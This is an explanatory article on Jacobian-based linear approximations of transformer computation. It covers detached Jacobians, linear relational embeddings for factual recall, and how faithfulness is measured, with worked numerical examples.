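# Jacobian-based linear approximations of how transformers transform concepts

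## What a Jacobian says about one step of a transformer's computation

A Jacobian-based linear approximation replaces part of a neural network with a matrix. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, that part may be a single layer or everything from a middle layer to the output. The matrix is the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of the part's outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at one particular input. It describes approximately how small changes to that input, in any direction, change the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, want such matrices because they can average them, invert them or split them into simpler pieces, whereas they can do very little directly with dozens of nonlinear layers. However, the Jacobian can change with the input.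 A model may complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and "Carol Jantsch plays the" with "tuba", but the two prompts produce different inputs to the part being approximated, so a Jacobian computed for one prompt may be a poor approximation for the other.

### Hidden states and the layers that change them

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it holds a vector, a list of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding that depends on the token alone, and each layer then computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for this running sum, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The value of the sum at one position after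 a given layer is the hidden state. In a recent survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is attention, the only component that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the hidden state at the current position by one learned matrix, and the hidden states at that position and all earlier ones by another. It takes the dot product of the first result with each of the others to get scores, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Finally, it multiplies the same current and earlier hidden states by further learned matrices and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix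 W₁, which usually produces a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂ to return to the original size. The simplest common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

In most current models, a normalization step rescales the hidden state to a standard size before it enters attention or the MLP. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

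Most of this computation is already linear, including addition and multiplication by a fixed matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head is also linear once its attention weights are fixed. But those weights depend on the hidden states, σ transforms each number nonlinearly, and normalization divides by a size that changes with the input. A linear approximation has to handle each of these nonlinearities, and the methods differ mostly in how they do it.

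### Concepts as directions

A matrix acting on hidden states can map between concepts only if concepts correspond to something in the hidden state. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", though they allow for concepts with no natural human description. The usual proposal, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in hidden-state space. The projection of a hidden state h onto φ, φᵀh, then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should shift the model's behaviour accordingly.

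The idea goes back to word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman", so adding a single vector takes male words to female ones. The pattern is less reliable than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. In transformers, whether a concept appears linear also depends heavily on how one defines it. The survey cites a model that other researchers had trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers on its hidden states could tell black stones from white only 62 to 75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours".

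Models represent days of the week and months of the year as points on circles, and the numbers they use in two-digit addition as points on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong claim that every feature is a clean linear direction is almost certainly false for transformers. There is a lot of support for the weaker claim that some features are. The paper suggests that one reason is that normalization repeatedly rescales hidden states, which would favour encoding information in a vector's direction over its length.

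This hypothesis is separate from the claim that a model's *computation* is linear. A model could represent "trumpet player" as a direction in a middle layer and still compute the word "trumpet" from it nonlinearly. The Jacobian concerns the computation. Given a direction v for some concept in the earlier state, the product Jv is the rate at which the later state changes as one adds more of v. This rate exists even if the computation is nonlinear, but its existence doesn't establish how far one can extrapolate from it.

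### Slope, displacement and constant

Let F be the part of the model under study, with a vector s going in and a vector F(s) coming out. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the standard definition. The Jacobian J at a point s₀ is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, and the entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. If F is differentiable at s₀, then

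F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

and the error shrinks faster than the displacement s − s₀ as the displacement goes to zero. This is the first-order Taylor approximation, or linearization. Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms that do not contain s gives

F(s) ≈ Js + b, where b = F(s₀) − Js₀.

The approximation multiplies the input by a matrix J and adds a constant vector b, which makes it an affine map. It is not strictly linear, because doubling the input of a linear map must double its output, and adding a constant breaks this rule. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with f(x) = x + 1. J alone converts a change in one hidden state into a change in another, but computing the second hidden state itself also requires b.

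A small example has everything in it. Take F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁², x₁x₂) at the point (1, 2), where F equals (1, 2). The first output has derivatives 2x₁ and 0, the second has x₂ and x₁, so at this point the rows of J are (2, 0) and (2, 1). Then Js₀ = (2, 4) and the constant is b = (1, 2) − (2, 4) = (−1, −2). The affine map is therefore (2x₁ − 1, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2), which returns (1, 2) at the starting point, as it should. Away from the starting point it does less well:

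| Step from (1, 2) | Change predicted by J | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in x₁ | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.21, 0.20) |
| 1 in x₁ | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 1 in both x₁ and x₂ | (2, 3) | (3, 4) |

The prediction for x₁² misses about 5% of the true change for the small step and a third of it for the step of 1. For the second output, x₁x₂, the prediction is exact at any distance if x₂ is fixed, because the output is then linear in x₁. An error appears only when both factors change. Attention likewise multiplies a weight by a vector, and both depend on the input.

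By the chain rule, an MLP's Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ, because σ acts on each number separately. With ReLU, those slopes are 1 for the inner neurons with positive input and 0 for the rest. The linearization is therefore exact until some neuron's input crosses zero, when the true slope changes abruptly but J stays fixed. Because a layer adds its update to the residual stream, its full Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the update. The identity term passes a direction through the layer unchanged, and the other term describes what the layer adds to it.

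For real layers and small steps, the approximation is decent. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tests it on 46 transformer-layer Jacobians, using displacements from minus one half to one half times a chosen vector. For multiples under a tenth, the error stayed around 5%. But replacing one concept with another, such as Miles Davis with Carol Jantsch, rarely takes so small a step, and calculus doesn't guarantee that the approximation holds over larger ones. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues use the affine map above for facts of this kind in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), and they note that it is reasonable only if F is nearly linear across all the subjects. This has to be tested, and the result can differ between relations.

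### Columns, rows and singular vectors

Each column of the Jacobian shows how a small change in one input affects all the outputs. In the example, the first column is (2, 2), so a small change in x₁ changes both outputs by twice as much. The second column is (0, 1), so a small change in x₂ changes only the second output. Each row shows how one output depends on all the inputs. The first row is (2, 0), so the first output does not depend on x₂, at least at this point.

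Singular vectors combine the two readings. Any matrix can be split into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, each pair with a gain called the singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. In the example, a unit step along (0.97, 0.26) produces a change of length 2.92 along (0.66, 0.75), and a unit step along (−0.26, 0.97) produces a change of length 0.68 along (−0.75, 0.66). The first pair accounts for most of the matrix's effect. A transformer's Jacobian may have thousands of rows and columns, and a short list of high-gain pairs is far easier to examine than millions of separate entries. However, the decomposition finds the directions with the largest gain, and neither direction in a pair has to correspond to a recognisable concept, so their meaning needs separate evidence.

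### Relations as matrices before transformers

The idea of representing a relation between concepts as a matrix predates the transformer. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying a person's vector by the matrix for "father" should give a vector close to that of the person's father. Its simplest illustration uses the digits 0 to 9, with addition that wraps around after 9. If the digits are placed evenly on a circle, 36 degrees apart, then adding 3 is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees.

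They did not place the digits by hand. The method started from facts in the form (concept, relation, concept) and adjusted all the vectors and matrices together by gradient ascent. Minimizing the distance between the product Ra and the correct answer b would not have worked, since shrinking everything to zero achieves that trivially. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximized the sum over all facts of

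log [ exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σᵥ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²) ]

where v runs over every known concept. The numerator rewards landing near the right answer and the denominator penalizes landing near the others. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts about digits, the system completed all 90 correctly, with the digits on a circle and the relations as rotations, in an order of its own.

A harder test used two family trees with 12 relations and 112 facts. Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* reports that three-dimensional vectors were enough to complete every fact, even with 12 left out of training. Earlier neural networks had typically made one or two errors with only four left out. On a larger, real family tree, the system consistently mistook "brother of" for "son of the parents of", which makes every man his own brother.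 Paccanaro and Hinton attribute this to the lack of any mechanism for variable binding, which would be needed to express the rule that the two people must differ. A follow-up, *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001), extended the scheme to trees and lists.

This work shows that one can build a space in which relations are matrices. It leaves open whether a language model, which learns only to predict the next token, ends up with such a space, because the training objective here required linearity. Hernandez and colleagues borrowed the name for their linear relational embeddings (LREs), but they compute the matrix from an existing model's Jacobian, with no training, so a good fit is a finding about the model.

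### What every method has to choose

To define a Jacobian for a transformer, one has to choose which two points in the computation to differentiate between. Hernandez and colleagues go from a middle-layer hidden state at the subject's last token to the last-layer state that predicts the object, so their matrix concerns the answer to one question. The Jacobian lens, a readout of hidden states from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, goes from a hidden state at one position to the final layer at that position and every later one in the text. It therefore covers anything the state might lead the model to say from there on. A Jacobian that spans more layers also multiplies more layers' Jacobians together, so there are more places for the slope to change.

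An ordinary derivative lets everything vary, including attention weights and normalization factors. One can instead freeze some of these at their values for the given input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this throughout the network and obtains a "detached" Jacobian, which multiplies the input to give the model's output almost exactly, with no constant b. The toy function shows that a frozen matrix can reproduce the output at a point but mispredict how it changes nearby. Freezing one x₁ at its value of 1 in each product gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). This matrix sends (1, 2) to the correct output (1, 2), whereas the ordinary J gives (2, 4). But for a step of 0.1 in x₁, it predicts a change of (0.1, 0), while the actual change is (0.21, 0.20).

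A Jacobian from a single input also mixes effects that hold across inputs with effects specific to that one, so most methods average Jacobians over several inputs. Hernandez and colleagues use eight examples of one relation, and the Jacobian lens uses a thousand varied prompts. Averaging keeps the part of the Jacobian that is the same across inputs and blurs the rest. For example, the slope of x₁² is 2 at x₁ = 1 and 6 at x₁ = 3, so the average, 4, is wrong at both points. The slope of x₁x₂ with respect to x₁ is 2 at both points if x₂ stays at 2, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Which case a transformer resembles depends on the inputs one averages over.

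Finally, one must choose a basis, the set of directions in which to read the Jacobian. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation does change the individual entries of a Jacobian between two hidden states, so a large number in row 312, column 87 means nothing by itself. The singular values stay the same and the singular vectors rotate with the space, which is one reason to prefer them. Others use the unembedding to read the output side as scores for words, or rewrite both sides in the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The rotation argument doesn't apply to the inner neurons of an MLP, because σ acts on each number separately and so fixes the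 axes. A single row or column can be worth reading there.

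## Computing the Jacobian and deciding what to hold fixed

For a single MLP, one can write out the Jacobian by hand as W₂DW₁. For longer stretches of a transformer, software computes it by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation in turn. If the stretch consists of n steps with Jacobians J₁, J₂ and so on, its own Jacobian is the product

J = Jₙ ⋯ J₂J₁

Automatic differentiation multiplies a single vector by each of these matrices in turn, starting from either end of the product. This avoids the unnecessary computation of multiplying all the matrices together.

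### Rows, columns and single directions

Reverse mode starts at the output with a vector u that holds a weight for each output. It multiplies uᵀ by Jₙ, the Jacobian of the last step, and then by the Jacobian of each earlier step in turn, back to the input. The result is uᵀJ, which is row i of the Jacobian if u has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Training uses the same backward pass. The only output there is the model's error, so one pass gives its derivative with respect to every parameter. Forward mode starts at the input with a direction v and ends with Jv, which is column j if v has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. For the toy function (x₁², x₁x₂) at (1, 2), a backward pass with u = (1, 0) returns the first row, (2, 0), and a forward pass with v = (1, 0) returns the first column, (2, 2).

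Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Computing a Jacobian between two such states takes 4,096 passes in forward or reverse mode, and its 16.8 million entries occupy 67 megabytes in single precision. One prompt takes little time. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports about 10 seconds for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, whose states have 3,072 numbers, and 20 seconds for the larger Qwen 3 14B in double precision. Each run produces a separate matrix for every input token, because a backward pass reaches all positions at once. Averaging over many prompts takes much more compute. The Jacobian lens uses a thousand prompts, so it needs at least four million backward passes for a model with 4,096-dimensional states, although the same passes can supply the matrices for every layer.

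Often nobody needs the full matrix. If only the score for "trumpet" matters, a single backward pass from that score gives its derivative with respect to every entry of the hidden state. If only one input direction matters, such as the difference between two subjects, the Jacobian-vector product Jv is enough. Forward mode computes it directly. Software that offers only reverse mode can get the same result from two backward passes, as Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, do in their study of why linear maps fit some relations better than others. The construction takes two steps:

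1. Treat u as a variable and run a backward pass to get Jᵀu.
2. Take the dot product of Jᵀu with v. This equals u·(Jv), so its derivative with respect to u is Jv, which a second backward pass computes.

In the toy example, with u = (a, b), the first pass gives (2a + 2b, b). The dot product with v = (1, 1) is 2a + 3b, and its derivative with respect to a and b is (2, 3), the change that J predicts for a unit step in both inputs. Rohweder and colleagues note that this method takes a constant number of forward and backward passes, however large the hidden state is. However, the method cannot use fused attention, the fast implementations that merge all the steps of attention into one operation, because those do not support second derivatives.

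An average Jacobian can also be applied to a vector v without building a matrix, by averaging the products Jv over several inputs. Building the matrix is worthwhile if one wants to invert it or apply it to thousands of hidden states. Lanczos iteration finds the singular vectors with the largest singular values from repeated products with J and Jᵀ, without building the full matrix. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* uses it to get the top 16 singular vectors in Gemma 3 4B for prompts of up to 100 tokens, with some loss of precision.

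### What normalization does to a derivative

Normalization usually divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Doubling the vector doubles the divisor too, so the output stays the same. Dividing by the vector's length has the same effect up to a constant factor and makes the arithmetic simpler. Its Jacobian at x is

J = (1/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ), where x̂ = x/‖x‖.

The bracket removes the part of a displacement that lies along x, and the factor in front scales the rest inversely with the length of x. Changing only the length of the hidden state therefore has no effect on the output, and a step of a given size in any other direction has less effect when the hidden state is longer.

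Hernandez and colleagues point out that the model applies layer normalization at least twice between a subject's hidden state and the predicted object, once before the hidden state enters the later computation and once before the unembedding. A Jacobian may therefore get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. They measured the error by comparing the true change in output between two subjects with the change that the averaged Jacobian predicts in the same direction. The true change was about 2.5 times the prediction for athletes and their sports, 3.1 times for objects and their categories, 4.2 times for countries and their capitals, and 4.3 times for names and birthplaces. Their linear maps therefore include a slope factor above 1.

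Normalization alone can produce this kind of error. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) already have length 1, so dividing by length leaves them unchanged, and the true change from the first to the second is (−1, 1). The Jacobian at (1, 0) has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the Jacobian at (0, 1) has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Their average is half the identity matrix, which predicts a change of (−0.5, 0.5). This prediction has the right direction but half the correct length. The straight line between the two points passes through (0.5, 0.5), a shorter vector where the slope is steeper, and neither endpoint's Jacobian reflects this. A transformer has many other nonlinear steps, so normalization may not account for the whole measured gap.

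### The detached Jacobian

Normalization also makes the ordinary Jacobian a poor tool for rebuilding the output. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by length gives (0.6, 0.8). But the ordinary Jacobian at that point sends (3, 4) to (0, 0), so the constant b has to supply the entire output. If we instead hold the divisor fixed at 5, the Jacobian is one fifth of the identity, and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0.6, 0.8) with no constant.

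The detached Jacobian applies this move to the whole model. It builds on an observation that Mohan and colleagues made in 2019 about networks for removing noise from images. If a network uses only ReLU and has no biases, meaning no constant vectors added after its matrix multiplications, then multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. Differentiating F(cx) = cF(x) with respect to c at c = 1 gives

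J(x)x = F(x)

so the ordinary Jacobian times the input reproduces the output exactly. Transformers do not scale in this way, but one can make them do so at a given input by freezing the right factors at the values they took on that prompt:

| Operation | Frozen | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | the divisor | the vector itself |
| Attention | the weight on each position | the vectors that the weights combine |
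| SiLU activation, x·sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) | x |
| Gated MLP, SiLU(Wx) ⊗ Zx | SiLU(Wx) | Zx |

The last row describes the MLP in Llama 3 and many other current models, which multiplies the input by two matrices, W and Z, passes one result through SiLU (also known as Swish) and multiplies the two together entry by entry. Freezing only the sigmoid would not work there, because it would leave a product of two quantities that both scale with x, and the derivative of that product, times x, is twice the output. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) therefore freezes the whole SiLU factor. Calling PyTorch's `detach` function on a quantity freezes it, so that PyTorch treats it as a constant during differentiation without changing its value or the model's output.

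With these factors frozen, every operation multiplies its input by some matrix, and chaining or adding such operations gives another matrix. If the model has no biases, nothing is left over. The output y for a prompt with embeddings x₀, x₁, …, xₖ is then

y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ

where the plus sign marks the detached version. Each matrix depends on the whole prompt, because the attention weights and gates do, but it multiplies only the embedding of its own token. A bias anywhere along the way would add a term that no such matrix supplies.

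Golden tested this on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families, the largest being a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction error relative to the output was about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of this work, tests models up to Qwen 3 14B and reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, as expected if the identity is exact and only rounding error remains. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, did not come close to reproducing the output.

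But the identity follows from algebra and would also hold for an untrained model with random weights. The small errors confirm that the code is correct, but they aren't evidence that a trained model computes anything in a simple or linear way. How interesting the method is therefore depends on what the matrices look like.

These Jacobians are dominated by very few directions. A common measure of this is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. For the 2 × 2 toy Jacobian it is about 1.05. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports averages across 100 short phrases of 1.01 for the first token's matrix in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, although these matrices have thousands of rows and columns.

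To interpret the singular vectors, Golden converts output directions to words with the unembedding matrix and matches input directions to the nearest token embeddings. In Llama 3.2 3B, which continues the Marin prompt with "most", the leading output directions decode to candidates such as "most", and the input directions match "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated tokens. One can also compute the Jacobian only up to an intermediate layer. The early layers give gibberish. In later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which continues the prompt with "Golden", words for bridges appear first, followed by places around San Francisco and then "Golden".

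Part of this result follows from the method itself. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends almost every input to a multiple of the same output direction. Because the matrices' products add up to the model's output, the leading direction for the tokens that contribute most has to resemble that output, and so has to decode to likely next words. The weaker singular vectors and the intermediate layers are more informative, because the method doesn't require "coast", "span" and "deck" to appear in the last layers of Qwen 3 14B when the prediction is "only". The broader claims have less support. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* proposes that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 share a strategy of putting common, grammatical continuations in the first singular vector, but counts only 21 of the 100 phrases as examples.

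Golden's steering experiment applies a matrix to a prompt it was not computed for. It computes the detached Jacobian from the embeddings to a middle layer on the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixes the result into that prompt's hidden states. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B, asked about a trip to Arizona, produced a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* treats this as evidence that the matrix captures semantic content. But there are only three examples, and a matrix with a stable rank near 1 would push almost any prompt in nearly the same direction, much as adding one fixed vector would. The experiment does not show that the matrix as a whole remains valid on new inputs.

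### Why exact reconstruction does not predict changes

A single SiLU is enough to show the problem. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881, so SiLU(2) = 2 × 0.881 = 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives a slope of 0.881. The true slope has a second term, for the change in the sigmoid as x changes:

sigmoid(x) + x·sigmoid(x)(1 − sigmoid(x)) = 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091

| | Slope | Constant | Value at x = 2 | Value at x = 3 |
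|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | varies | none | 1.762 | 2.858 |
| Tangent at 2 | 1.091 | −0.420 | 1.762 | 2.852 |
| Frozen at 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 1.762 | 2.642 |

Both lines give the correct value at x = 2. The frozen line does so without a constant term because it passes through the origin, and this is the only way in which it is more exact than the tangent. At x = 3, the tangent is off by 0.006 and the frozen line by 0.216.

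Smaller steps don't help the frozen line much. Moving from 2 to 2.1 raises SiLU by 0.1093. The tangent predicts 0.1091, and the frozen line predicts 0.0881. However small the step, the frozen line still misses 19% of the change. Its slope can also have the wrong sign. At x = −2 the frozen slope is 0.119 but the true slope is −0.091, so the frozen line predicts a rise when a small increase in x lowers the output.

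Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian holds only at the input where it is computed and becomes "extremely different" a short distance away. He argues that a model only ever receives embeddings of actual tokens, so there is little need to know what happens at points in between. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain one prediction, but it doesn't help with replacing one concept by another. "Carol Jantsch" is also made of actual tokens, and a matrix frozen on "Miles Davis" has the wrong gates and attention weights for that input.

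The frozen Jacobian is the right one for dividing an existing output among the tokens that contributed to it, because the contributions add up exactly to the output when the gates and attention weights are fixed at their values for that prompt. Predicting the effect of an edit or of a different subject requires the ordinary Jacobian, and calculating the new output itself also requires the constant term.

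### What freezing the attention weights leaves out

Some methods freeze only the attention weights and let everything else vary. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors from different positions, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, so a small change to the hidden states affects it in two ways:

change in output = (a₁Δv₁ + a₂Δv₂ + …) + (v₁Δa₁ + v₂Δa₂ + …)

Freezing the attention weights keeps the first bracket, which covers what the head copies, and drops the second, which covers where it attends. Suppose a head has equal scores for two positions whose vectors are the numbers 10 and 0, so it outputs 5. If an edit raises the first position's score by 1, that position's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.73 and the output rises to 7.3. The ordinary derivative predicts 7.5, and the frozen one predicts no change. When a model recalls a fact about Miles Davis, the subject's hidden state may affect both how strongly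 later positions attend to it and what they copy from it, and the frozen derivative includes only the effect on what they copy.

Letting the attention weights vary does not always solve this. If the head already puts 99.9% of its weight on one position, the derivative of the attention weights is close to zero, so the ordinary Jacobian also predicts almost no change. A large enough edit could still make the head shift most of its weight to another position.

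Freezing the attention patterns makes little difference for some purposes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes the Jacobian lens by ordinary backpropagation and reports that its qualitative results also hold with the patterns frozen. But the lens is an average over many prompts, so shifts in attention may still matter when predicting the effect of an edit on a single prompt.

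### Checking the code

It is easy to differentiate with respect to the wrong layer or position, or to leave something frozen by accident, and the resulting matrix will look perfectly normal. The standard check is a finite difference. One picks a random direction v and a small number ε, runs the model with the hidden state moved by εv each way, and compares

(F(s + εv) − F(s − εv)) / 2ε

with Jv. The two should agree closely, and the gap should shrink about fourfold each time one halves ε, until rounding errors take over.

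The reason to do this in double precision is that the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides by a tiny one, which magnifies rounding errors. For SiLU at x = 2 with ε = 0.00001, double precision matches the true slope to about ten digits, whereas single precision can be off by around 1%. In the 16-bit formats people usually use to run language models, 2.00001 rounds to 2, so the measured slope is zero. A deep model accumulates more rounding error than a single SiLU, so fewer digits will agree. However, a mistake such as a frozen gate usually causes a discrepancy of several per cent that no choice of ε removes.

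A detached Jacobian should fail this finite-difference test because the two shifted runs recompute the quantities it holds fixed. One can check it by multiplying it by the input embeddings and comparing the result with the model's output, or by repeating the finite difference with the gates, divisors and attention weights held at their values from the original run.

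## Estimating a linear map for a factual relation

A Jacobian computed on "Miles Davis plays the" may not be accurate for other musicians. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a Jacobian averaged over a few subjects of one relation can reproduce the model's answers for subjects left out of the average.

### From eight prompts to one map

For a relation such as *plays the instrument*, the procedure has five steps.

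1. Take eight facts and write a prompt for each. The prompt states the other seven facts, one per line, and ends with the eighth subject and the words of the relation, as in "Miles Davis plays the".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record two vectors. The first, sᵢ, is the hidden state at the subject's last token after some chosen layer. The second, oᵢ, is the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the object.
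3. Compute the Jacobian Jᵢ of oᵢ with respect to sᵢ, and the constant bᵢ = oᵢ − Jᵢsᵢ.
4. Average the eight Jacobians to get W and the eight constants to get b.
5. For a new subject with hidden state s, compute LRE(s) = βWs + b, where β is the slope factor, and unembed the result to get a predicted token.

The prompt includes seven completed facts because many words could follow "Miles Davis plays the", and the examples make the model more likely to name an instrument. The subject's last token is the first position where the model has read the whole name, and earlier studies found that models collect facts about a subject there.

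This is the ordinary derivative, with nothing frozen, but sᵢ is the only state that changes at its layer. The states at "plays" and "the" after the same layer stay fixed, even if they have already picked up information about Davis from earlier layers, so the map leaves out any such information.

### What the averaging assumes

Hernandez and colleagues justify the averages by writing the model's computation as an affine map plus an error:

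F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s)

They assume that ε and its derivative both average to zero over the relation's subjects. The Jacobians at individual subjects then vary around W, and averaging enough of them recovers W. F can be curved, as long as the curvature doesn't shift the Jacobians in a consistent direction across subjects.

The assumption is not quite enough to give the correct constant. In the x² example again, with subjects at 1 and 3, the slopes are 2 and 6, which average to 4. The line 4x − 3 gives the correct outputs, 1 and 9, so ε is zero at both subjects, and the errors in slope, −2 and 2, cancel. The assumption therefore holds exactly. But the two tangents have constants of −1 and −9, which average to −5, and the line 4x − 5 is too low by 2 at both subjects. Calculating the constant from the averaged slope, as the mean output minus 4 times the mean input, gives the correct −3. The derivation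 in the paper's appendix does this, but the published estimator averages the tangents' constants. The resulting error is the same for every subject, so it doesn't affect the differences between subjects, but it can change which token scores highest.

### Faithfulness as a measure

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token, out of the whole vocabulary, matches the model's. Hernandez and colleagues compare only the first token of each answer and leave out facts that the model gets wrong. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter open model used for their main results, correctly answers about half of the roughly 11,000 facts in their dataset. This leaves very few facts for some relations. For example, GPT-J's score for the gender it associates with an occupation is based on about ten facts.

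Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy against the true object rather than agreement with the model's output. The two scores coincide on facts the model gets right. On other facts, a map that reproduces the model's mistake is faithful only in the original sense. Christ and colleagues reran the Jacobian procedure with eight examples on the same relations and got a mean of 0.41, but because the measures differ, this can't be compared directly with the original scores.

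A map can score well while ignoring the subject. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. GPT-J gets most of these landmarks right, so a constant that always decodes to "Antarctica" would have scored higher than the original LRE, which scored 0.56. The problem is smaller across all relations, where mean faithfulness on GPT-J is 0.17 when β is set to zero and only the constant b remains.

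Scoring only the first token also causes problems. In the original dataset, the first GPT-J token uniquely identifies 93% of a relation's objects on average, but only 54% of universities and 41% of fathers. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, begins its answer with "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, which gives little information about where they studied. For presidents' birth and election years, their maps at first scored a perfect 1.00 because the tokenizer puts the space before a year in its own token, and the map and the model both predicted that space. After they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

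### Which relations fit

The 47 relations cover facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. For each one, Hernandez and colleagues repeated the procedure 24 times with different random examples and averaged the scores. In 48% of the relations, the map matched GPT-J on more than 60% of subjects. The range is very wide:

| Relation | Distinct objects | Faithfulness on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 |
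| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 0.59 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 |

The score for past tenses is hard to explain by guessing, since almost every verb has a different answer. The score for instruments is less impressive because there are only six possible answers. The relations with the lowest scores mostly have names of people or companies as answers. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried scored above 6% on them.

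Results on other models are broadly similar. The relations fall in much the same order on GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, two older open models, as on GPT-J, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found faithfulness of 0.88 for capitals, 0.07 for fathers and 0.05 for CEOs. Some relations that were middling on GPT-J did much better on OLMo, such as instruments (0.89) and landmarks' countries (0.80). But part of the difference may come from tuning, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β separately for each relation, using the same subjects they then scored.

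### Simpler maps and trained ones

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four alternatives:

- The identity map unembeds the middle-layer state directly.
- Translation adds the mean of o − s over the examples, as in the old word-vector arithmetic.
- Linear regression fits an affine map to the same eight pairs of states.
- The last alternative applies the LRE procedure to the subject's raw embedding, before any layer has processed it.

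The LRE did best in all four categories of relation. The weak scores on raw embeddings show that the early layers have to add something to the subject's state before the map can work well, so the map doesn't simply associate particular words with particular answers.

Regression does worse than the Jacobian because eight pairs contain so little information. Eight subjects differ from one another along at most seven independent directions, and GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. A new subject will differ from the eight mostly in directions the regression has no data on. A Jacobian computed from even one prompt has a slope for every direction.

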